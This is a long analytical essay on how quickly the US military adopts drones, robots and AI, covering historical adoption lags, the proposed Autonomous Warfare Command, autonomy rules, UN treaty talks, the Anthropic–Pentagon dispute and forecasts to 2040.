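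The alternative to added autonomy is a human operator with a radio link. This works well against an enemy that can't jam the link, as the Predator showed for years. When an enemy does jam it, most unmanned systems drift off course or crash. Ukrainian units have responded by adding limited autonomous functions, such as software that recognizes targets or helps with navigation, and these are now routine. American units that don't face jamming have less reason to accept the extra risk of autonomy.

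How urgent this is depends partly on Russia. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the same paper, CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from every engagement. Much of the argument that the United States is falling behind depends on this second claim, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Russia may be ahead in trying such weapons in combat without having one that works reliably.

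Competition from existing weapons hinders large unmanned aircraft the most, because American fighters work and the Air Force is buying more of them. Collaborative Combat Aircraft, like the Navy's Stingray, don't compete directly with crewed fighters. They will carry extra missiles or sensors for those fighters, so nobody has to decide whether an unmanned aircraft could do the fighter's job. Small attack drones compete with artillery shells and missiles, which American forces have in better supply than Ukraine did in early 2024.

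### A command to defend them

The Air Force dropped the Lightning Bug once nobody in the service needed it. Hegseth is trying to prevent a repeat by giving unmanned weapons their own headquarters. In April 2026 he told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, meaning one within a larger command. By 30 September he was proposing a bigger Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star officer in charge and some of the powers of a military service.

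The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November with these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying authority and service-like powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
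| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

A new combatant command of this kind needs a law. In their memo, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that without a law the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This would let the work continue but leave the command much weaker, since the next Secretary could withdraw those authorities by memo. West is a former Marine and energy trader, and Strasiser is a Navy SEAL senior chief who led the development of unmanned systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. Like the Lightning Bug's outside sponsors, they can move quickly but may not stay long.

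Hegseth also said that each service would set up a component, a smaller headquarters that supplies forces to the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). These components may matter more than the four-star post because they would put officers whose own work depends on unmanned systems inside the Army, Navy and Air Force, where they would take part in their service's budget arguments every year.

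Congress may pass the law, because the idea has support there too. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would create a robotics and autonomous systems command. The command would train forces, write doctrine and supply units to other commands, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The closest precedent is Special Operations Command. Congress ordered its creation in 1986 because the services had neglected their commando units, and gave it its own money to buy equipment. The command has kept those units well supplied ever since. But the services still recruit and promote its members, and they would probably do the same for the Autonomous Warfare Command unless Congress decides otherwise.

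On 29 June Hegseth created a second new office, a manager for unmanned systems who reports to the Deputy Secretary. It has received less publicity than the first office but has more immediate power. The manager can direct changes to the services' budgets for these systems, choose who signs the contracts, and decide when a system is ready for mass production. The Deputy Secretary settles any disagreement with a service about money. DASH and the Lightning Bug never had an advocate with close to this much authority.

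The manager's authority covers small aircraft, most unmanned boats, ground robots and autonomy software, but not existing major programs or unmanned aircraft the size of a fighter. The Air Force therefore keeps control of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the Navy keeps the Stingray. These are the aircraft that could one day compete with crewed ones, so the civilians have taken over the systems on which the services had least to lose.

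Staff software hardly needs such protection, since thousands of intelligence officers use Maven every week and would complain if it vanished. Added autonomy needs it most, because few officers build a career around the software inside a missile, and each manufacturer tends to promote a program that works only with its own drones. Now that the manager controls autonomy software, it has an official sponsor for the first time, but it does not yet have a community of users.

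### Who gets promoted

Under the November memo, the services should have received their instructions on robotics careers by 4 December. The Navy already has an enlisted specialty for this work, the Robotics Warfare Specialist rating, which it created in 2024 for sailors who operate and maintain unmanned systems. Like the Stingray's warrant officers, these sailors won't normally become admirals.

A career field for officers would matter more, provided it led to command. A young officer choosing a specialty will want to know which units robotics officers can lead and who has reached high rank that way. Even the Air Force's first career drone pilots are still years away from becoming generals. The new command would offer at least one four-star job, but Hegseth could give it to a fighter pilot or an infantry officer. He will probably have to do so for the first commander, because so few senior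 officers have spent their careers with unmanned systems.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft show how the career problem can arise even when a service wants the machine. In 2025 the Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California as the likely home of the first unit, and said it would need far fewer people than a unit of crewed aircraft because its drones wouldn't have to fly every day to stay ready. A smaller unit also means fewer commands and staff jobs, and fewer people to argue for the next version. The fighter pilots who direct these drones in the air will have a say in their future, and they have much more reason to support drones that help them than drones that replace them.

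More autonomy could eventually eliminate drone crews' jobs. CSIS estimates that it takes three to six people to hit a target with one small attack drone in Ukraine, including the pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. An army short of soldiers in wartime would welcome software that let the same team control ten drones, but in peacetime a drone unit might see it as a threat to its jobs.

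Staff software threatens a different group, the analysts and planners who do by hand what a program can do in minutes. They have less influence than pilots, and most of them seem to welcome the help. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Kelly worry about the effect on these workers' skills, and the Senate draft includes the senators' proposal for the Pentagon to assess how AI use affects skills that troops need in war. An analyst who has stopped checking images without software may not be able to tell when the software is wrong.

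### More money than the drones can use

Lack of money was the most common obstacle to earlier drones, but it is currently the weakest obstacle to military AI. The four contracts of July 2025 are worth at most $800 million, a small sum for software that could reach three million people. The budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is 240 times its starting budget.

Congress may not appropriate the amount requested, however, and a single large year would be a poor substitute for the steady funding that Grant considers essential. An office that grew from $225 million to near $54 billion would have to hire staff, write contracts and find factories all at once, and the next Congress might then cut its budget for spending badly. If the money came from the budgets for ships or fighters, the services would have a strong reason to want it back.

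Low prices give the Drone Dominance Program some protection. The plan was to buy the first 30,000 drones for about $5,000 each, or $150 million, and the last 150,000 for about $2,300 each, or $345 million. The drones are cheap because they do very little, and combat units will want some of the additions that helped make the Army's Aquila so expensive, including a night camera and a link that survives jamming. The Pentagon also wants its drones made in the United States, which probably raises the price.

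Growing requirements can cause problems for software too. Engineers built Maven for intelligence and targeting, but the Pentagon now wants it to form the backbone of a network linking all the services. CSIS warns that each added job makes this harder, because planning missions and keeping thousands of unmanned systems out of each other's way are different tasks from finding targets. Yet CSIS itself proposes a single system that would manage millions of simultaneous feeds and work with any approved equipment from any service, the kind of requirement that contributed to the failure of the stealth drone AARS. Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and grew one application at a time.

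### Distrust and the American rules

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though news reports often say it does. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who studies the area, decides that the weapon suits it and switches the weapon on may have exercised enough judgment.

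The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need", but must now tell Congress. Weapons that engage only targets a person has chosen, such as many guided missiles, count as semi-autonomous and are treated less strictly in practice.

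One provision that directly affects AI requires a system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because it has learned from new data. This is sensible, since an update that helps software recognize tanks in snow may make it worse at telling a tractor from a truck. But drone makers in Ukraine change their software constantly to keep up with Russian jamming. If the Pentagon takes months to test each change, American weapons will be out of date by the time testing ends. Faster testing would help more than weaker rules, and it would require more testers and test ranges.

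The Senate draft would make the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against a real enemy. But the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports, and the office could not easily take on the new job with what remained.

The rules are changing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. That describes its tone fairly, but the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable,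 and keeps commanders accountable for how they use them.

The Senate draft goes further than the current directive in defining what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and when the committees finished in June, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

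CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons to strike them. A drone that attacks a target chosen by a person counts as semi-autonomous, even if the person accepted a program's recommendation after a few seconds' thought. Without this change, the program that did most of the choosing might not get the stricter review that autonomous weapons receive.

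The gap between formally approving a strike and checking it matters more as targeting speeds up. Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets a day and an officer needs ten minutes to check each one. The checks would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. Two officers could spend only about one minute on each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics warned of this problem at a hearing in September 2026. A rule that requires only human approval would allow both the ten-minute and the one-minute check, because a person formally approves every strike in either case.

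The Navy's unmanned boats have given people more concrete reasons for distrust. In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents during tests off California. In one, a boat stalled and another hit its side, rode over its deck and fell back into the water. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support craft, throwing its captain overboard. Reuters attributed the accidents to software faults and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

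Unmanned boats can be useful despite these failures, and Ukraine has used them to sink Russian warships. But the failures show that autonomy can fail when one company's software controls another company's machine. Buying the two separately lets the Navy replace poor software without replacing the boat, but somebody has to test that they work together. A boat that speeds up near sailors without a command is the same sort of problem as a SWORDS robot that moves by itself.

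### No treaty before 2028

International law adds little to these limits for now. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. About 30 countries want a ban, but the United States doesn't. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the November 2026 meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, so the 128 participating countries will continue talking until 2028.

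Accounts of the meeting differ in tone but are consistent with the same decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that efforts to set rules had stalled. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reported that governments had agreed to start developing rules and had given experts two years to draft them, without deciding whether the text would be binding. During the drafting, an army that wants autonomous weapons faces no new ban from Geneva, but a country with doubts of its own, as Germany had about armed drones, may cite the talks as a reason to wait.

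### When the supplier objects

Manufacturers have usually wanted to sell unmanned weapons faster than the services wanted to buy them, as Foster-Miller did with SWORDS. But with AI, a supplier has imposed one of the limits.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract and said its model Claude was the most widely used of its kind in the department. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic asked about this, officials reportedly began to worry that it might try to restrict other uses. The Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to relax some of its terms but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that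 today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for them.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it. He allowed up to six months for replacing its products. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal court in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation challenged there.

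The later rulings also conflict. In August the California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

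The Pentagon has a serious argument apart from the way it treated the company. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how the country fights, and a commander can't plan around a tool that its maker might withdraw during an operation. NSPM-11 turns this concern into policy by requiring agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also bring in models from several suppliers, which makes any one refusal less damaging.

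Anthropic objected to supplying autonomous weapons on grounds of military value, so its refusal wouldn't count as resistance by the standard applied to the armed services. The company may be wrong about reliability, but it knows the faults of its own model better than its customers do. It refused to allow mass surveillance for other reasons, which had little to do with weapons.

The dispute deprived military staffs of a tool they were already using for intelligence and planning, even though it was about weapons that may not exist. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. Google had also limited its military work in 2018, when it declined to renew its work on Maven after thousands of its employees protested. Other companies continued the project. The Pentagon can probably replace any single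 supplier of staff software, though perhaps not quickly and not always with something as good.

### Pressure in both directions

Some people fear that the military will adopt AI too slowly. CSIS argues that indefinite caution carries its own risk, because Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it tries while the United States deliberates. The Army's failure to settle its doubts about SWORDS gives this argument some support. CSIS recommends experiments on training ranges, which would address much of the concern. They would put no civilians at risk and would produce the evidence that both supporters and doubters lack.

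Others fear that political pressure will override sound objections. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, starting from a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos was in a Ranger platoon. People made the mistake described in the title, so the example can't show that people always judge better than machines. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a more practical argument. The group accepts that autonomy helps when communications fail or decisions have to be fast, but it argues that unreliable weapons make a military less effective and wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions for that reason.

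Past cases give leaders no simple rule for when to overrule doubters. The Pentagon's testers judged the Predator ineffective shortly before it proved useful in Afghanistan, whereas the Navy rushed DASH into service and lost many of the aircraft. Scale partly explains the difference. Predators went to war a few at a time, with engineers close by to fix problems, while the Navy put DASH on its ships before it understood the faults.

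Several current arrangements lean toward the approach that failed with DASH. The new manager for unmanned systems must report production milestones to the Deputy Secretary, but also oversees operational tests and decides whether a system is ready for mass production. The manager can halt a system that doesn't work, but would then miss one of their own targets. The leading projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy face similar pressure. Their leaders must demonstrate progress to the Deputy Secretary every month, and intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months (Department of War, 2026). Frequent demonstrations can expose a failing project early, but they can also reward teams for choosing tests they know they will pass.

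An accident caused by haste could also slow adoption for years, as Kevin Fahey feared with SWORDS. The Senate draft provides for a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in autonomous systems, which would offer modest protection against both hasty adoption and unfounded refusal. Officers could check the record before rejecting a weapon because of a rumor, and testers could cite it to argue for a delay when a fault kept recurring.

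## How long adoption has taken, and what that implies for AI

An adoption lag is the number of years between a system's first successful demonstration and its adoption. For American drones and robots, it has ranged from two years to more than thirty, and several systems have still not been adopted. The table gives approximate dates for eight of these systems. The last column shows the lag calculated with another reasonable choice of date.

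| System | First successful demonstration | Adoption by US services | Lag in years | Lag with another date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target drones | 1937 | 1939 | 2 | 15 (start in 1924) |
| Assault drones | 1942 | Never | None | – |
| Reconnaissance drones | 1962 | 1964 | 2 | 24 (adoption in 1986) |
| Missile-armed drones | 1971 | 2002 | 31 | 1 (start in 2001) |
| Bomb-disposal robots | 1972, in Britain | By 2006 | At most 34 | – |
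| Armed ground robots | 2006 | Not yet | 20 so far | 16 so far (start in 2010) |
| Small attack drones | 2012 | Not yet | 14 so far | 2 (in Ukraine, 2022–2024) |
| Carrier drones | 2013 | Not yet | 13 so far | 74 so far (start in 1952) |

Measured adoption time can depend more on the chosen start date than on anything a service did. On 15 September 1924, the Navy flew a seaplane by radio through takeoff, maneuvers and landing, which Keane and Carr call the first such flight. After a failed test in December 1925, the project lay dormant until 1936. Counting from 1924 therefore includes more than a decade in which the fleet wasn't asking for a target drone.

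Changing the starting date affects the adoption lag most for missile-armed drones. A version of the Firebee fired a guided missile at a simulated target in 1971, 31 years before the Air Force was routinely arming its Predators with Hellfires. Counting from the first Hellfire launch from a Predator, in February 2001, gives a lag of about a year. Unlike the Firebee, the Predator could stay over a target for many hours and track its own position accurately. Ehrhard thinks the lack of a cheap, reliable way to determine a drone's location held back adoption for decades.

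The date of adoption can be just as doubtful. Strategic Air Command flew the Lightning Bug regularly from 1964, but the National Reconnaissance Office paid for it. If adoption requires a service to spend its own money, the date might instead be 1986, with the Navy's Pioneer. The British Army was using a bomb-disposal robot in Northern Ireland in 1972, and American forces had about 500 Talons in Iraq and Afghanistan by 2006. The 34 years between those dates is an upper limit on how long American adoption took, because American bomb squads had some robots before 2006.

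Small attack drones are a borderline case. American troops used the Switchblade, which dives into its target, in Afghanistan in 2012, but the Army and Marines are still setting up the schools that ordinary units need. The drone attacks launched from the carrier *Boxer* in 1952 are a poor starting point for measuring how long carrier drones took to adopt, since fewer than half of the six succeeded.

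### The median and the missing cases

The four systems that the services adopted took 2, 2, 31 and at most 34 years. The median is 16.5 years, but none of the four took close to that. Using the shortest lag in the table for each system lowers the median to 2 years, and using the longest raises it to 27.5.

Leaving out the unfinished cases makes adoption look quicker than it is, because a system that has already gone 20 years without being adopted can't end up with a short lag. If the services adopted all three unfinished systems before the end of 2026, which is far too optimistic, the median for all eight would be 17 years, counting the assault drone's lag as the longest. If the services never adopt those three, half of the eight will have no adoption date, and the median will be more than 34 years.

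Use can also grow quickly after a long delay, so the length of the delay is a poor guide to what happens after adoption. In a 2008 speech quoted in the preface to Ehrhard's study, Defense Secretary Gates said the military had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001. That is growth of nearly 60 percent a year.

### Threatened jobs and wars

Systems that threatened a core job, meaning work that a service's leading members see as their own, did worse than the others.

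| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened a core job | Missile-armed drones | Assault drones, carrier drones, armed ground robots |
| Left core jobs mostly alone | Target drones, reconnaissance drones, bomb-disposal robots | Small attack drones |

This fits the idea that officers protect their own work, but the evidence is weak. If threats made no difference, four adoptions among eight systems would still favor the unthreatening ones at least this strongly about 24 percent of the time by chance. Anyone who sorts the systems today also knows which ones were adopted, which makes it easy to see a threat in the ones that weren't.

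Three of the four adoptions also came during a war or as one was starting, and only target drones arrived in peacetime. But the United States has been at war in nearly half of the calendar years since 1937, so even if wars had no effect, there would be about a 26 percent chance of three or more of the four falling in wartime. And it was during wars that the military cancelled the assault drone in 1944 and kept SWORDS behind sandbags in 2007. Eight cases are only a rough guide, and they can't separate the effect of war from the effect of threatened jobs.

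### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a more general theory, which he called adoption-capacity theory. According to the theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization must change to use it. The money needed depends on the price of each unit and whether commercial firms already make the underlying technology. The organizational change needed depends on whether the innovation alters what a military sees as its main task or lowers the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots.

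Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganization, so money was the main obstacle for states that wanted them. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganization, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare but failed. Suicide bombing was cheap but hard for established groups to adopt. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older organizations such as the Provisional IRA never did.

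Horowitz measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its age. Critics on H-Diplo, a scholarly forum, thought size was a better measure. The dispute hardly matters for the American services, which are both old and very large, so either measure predicts that they will have trouble adapting.

The theory accounts well for target drones, which were cheap and threatened nobody, and for carrier drones, which are expensive and threaten aviators' careers. It explains bomb-disposal robots poorly, because a service that is able to adopt a technology may still see no need for it. The robots were fairly cheap and took over a job that few people would fight to keep, yet American forces didn't use them in large numbers until roadside bombs began killing soldiers in Iraq.

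### What the theory predicts for AI

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI but cautioned that AI is a technology with many uses rather than a single military innovation. He expected Project Maven to be relatively easy to adopt because software that sorts drone video doesn't disrupt high-status jobs or the way a service operates. He expected large swarms of cheap drones to be much harder to adopt because they would require new specialties and promotion paths, and could challenge the preference for small numbers of expensive crewed aircraft.

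The next table extends this reasoning to staff software, added autonomy and new unmanned vehicles, with the vehicles divided by size and purpose. The dates are rough judgments, made on the assumption that the United States doesn't enter a major war.

| Kind of AI | Cost | Organizational change | Expected adoption by US services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff software | Low | Low | Before 2030 |
| Small unmanned vehicles | Low | Moderate | 2028–2031 |
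| Autonomy added to existing weapons | Low for each weapon, high for testing | Moderate | 2030–2035 |
| Large vehicles that help crews | High | Moderate | 2032–2037 |
| Large vehicles that replace crews | High | High | After 2040, if at all |

Staff software is already close to full adoption. Maven began in 2017 and gained a regular place in the budget in 2026, so even the easiest case took about nine years to meet the full definition. Thousands of people were using it well before then. Newer programs should need less time because many of the same offices have already worked with Maven. For small drones, the main delay is in training units and building up stocks.

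The date for added autonomy includes several years for testing. Prototypes of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the main example of large vehicles that help crews, flew in 2025. Adding 12 years, GAO's average for a new weapon, would give 2037. The Air Force could field these aircraft sooner because it wants them. For vehicles that replace crews, the closest parallel is the missile-armed drone, which took 31 years to adopt. Adding 31 years to the X-47B's landing in 2013 gives 2044.

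### What other people expect

Published forecasts mostly predict what AI will be able to do, and few give dates for military adoption. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The respondents' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032. Fifty-seven percent expected benefits from combining AI with robotics within ten years, by about 2036.

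These answers fit the table above only if the military adopts AI capabilities several years after they become available, and the respondents seem to expect that delay. When asked what would hold back the military's use of AI, roughly a quarter of those who answered cited slow, outdated purchasing, and many others cited a shortage of skilled people or data locked in separate systems. One complained that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still."

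The specialists in Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030* (2025) thought the biggest advances might come in logistics, intelligence and decision-making, with "killer robots" mattering less. This agrees with the theory's ranking. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, suggests that the Army could end up with large numbers of cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones. Much of the paper's evidence on drones comes from Steckler's experience as an Army aviation officer.

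Official targets are far more ambitious. According to Kiplinger's *Warfare Revolution*, the Pentagon wants troops and civilian staff to have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and units that adopt AI too slowly could lose funding. The Army hopes to "produce and procure millions of drones" within two to three years. These targets show how hard leaders are pushing, but Replicator fell far short even though its leaders also pushed hard.

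### Reasons to expect faster adoption

Software can change a weapon without changing its hardware. Horowitz pointed out in a 2018 article that a Reaper flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside as one flown by a pilot. The Air Force wouldn't need new aircraft or hangars. But crews still have to accept the update. A defense official told Steckler that a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

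Added autonomy can also be cheap. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone, and CSIS found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If a drone costs $500 and 15 percent get through, each arrival costs about $3,300. With the module, the drone costs $800, but if 75 percent get through, each arrival costs about $1,070. The saving would be much smaller without heavy jamming.

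Commercial methods have already produced one American weapon very quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces used it in combat against Iran less than a year later. LUCAS flies into its target, so in a sense it does the job the Navy gave the TDR-1 in 1944. But this was wartime use of a new weapon, and the services will have adopted LUCAS only if they keep buying it after the war. Producing drones in much larger numbers would be harder, because American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals.

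Rapid progress in AI is a weaker reason to expect a shorter adoption lag than it first appears. The lag begins only once a system has been shown to work, so better AI mostly makes that demonstration happen sooner. It doesn't change officers' career incentives or supply a missing budget line. AI could shorten the lag if it took over some of the work that causes delay, such as running simulated tests or preparing safety documents, but commanders would still have to trust the results.

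Ukraine shows that much of the delay is a choice. Before 2022, it took one to two years to approve an unmanned system, and it has since cut that to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a system goes bad, "we simply stop using it." That works much less well for an aircraft that costs tens of millions of dollars than for a cheap drone. Even in Ukraine, senior officials at first resisted small explosive drones because the drones seemed too low-tech. The first F-16 fighters arrived 15 months after the United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have them. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, but training pilots for such a complicated aircraft was still slow.

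### Reasons to expect slower adoption

Testing takes years for larger systems. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in response to an urgent request from commanders. It first flew in 2013, a year after the contract, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to give it up. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered the staff of its operational testing office cut by nearly 74 percent. The cuts might get weapons to units sooner, but the units would know less about how those weapons fail, and troops tend to leave behind weapons they don't trust.

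Data and networks cause a different kind of delay. The military keeps much of its data in separate systems at different levels of classification, so a model that works well on the public internet may have little data to use on a secret network. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said its data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. Daniels also warns in *AI and autonomy in contested operations* that American forces should expect poor connections or none in most future operations. Staff software that depends on a distant data center could fail in the battles where commanders most want it.

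Training is improving, but on a small scale. The Army's new attack-drone course lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marines' courses last from two days to fifteen. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. More autonomy should eventually reduce the skill required, but Ukraine, which has made progress with autonomy, still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

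Doctrine, the agreed way of fighting that units learn and practice, may be the slowest part of adoption. Starting in 2014, the Army paired Shadow drones with Apache helicopters. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could handle, so some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the program until 2025 and named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army had adopted the pairing by most official measures, but what units took with them when they deployed was better evidence of adoption.

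Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the American gap in military AI comes from institutions rather than technology. This is slightly overstated for small drones, which still can't run the best vision software, but it fits staff software and large aircraft. On balance, the reasons to adopt AI quickly are strongest where nobody has to reorganize. The reasons for delay apply mainly to weapons that need testing with troops nearby or would change who does the fighting.

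### Signs to watch

Contracts and user counts won't settle the question, because both can grow without much real use. These signs would be more informative.

| What to check | Sign of faster adoption | Sign of slower adoption |
|---|---|---|
| New AI models on classified networks | Regular use within a few months of public release | Waits of a year or more, or use only in pilot projects |
| Approval of software updates for weapons | Weeks | A year or more |
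| Small attack drones in ordinary units | Units use them up in routine training and order more | Units keep them in storage or leave them behind when they deploy |
| Funding in the 2028 and 2029 budgets | Steady money in the services' regular budgets | One large year followed by cuts |
| Officers who specialize in unmanned systems | They compete for major commands by the early 2030s | Outsiders hold nearly all the senior posts |
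| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Full squadrons by about 2032 | Still in trials, or orders cut to pay for crewed fighters |

A serious accident or a large war could overturn any of these estimates. LUCAS will provide a peacetime test. If the services are still buying and training with it four years after the fighting with Iran ends, it will have done better than the Lightning Bug, whose unit lasted just under four years after the fall of Saigon.
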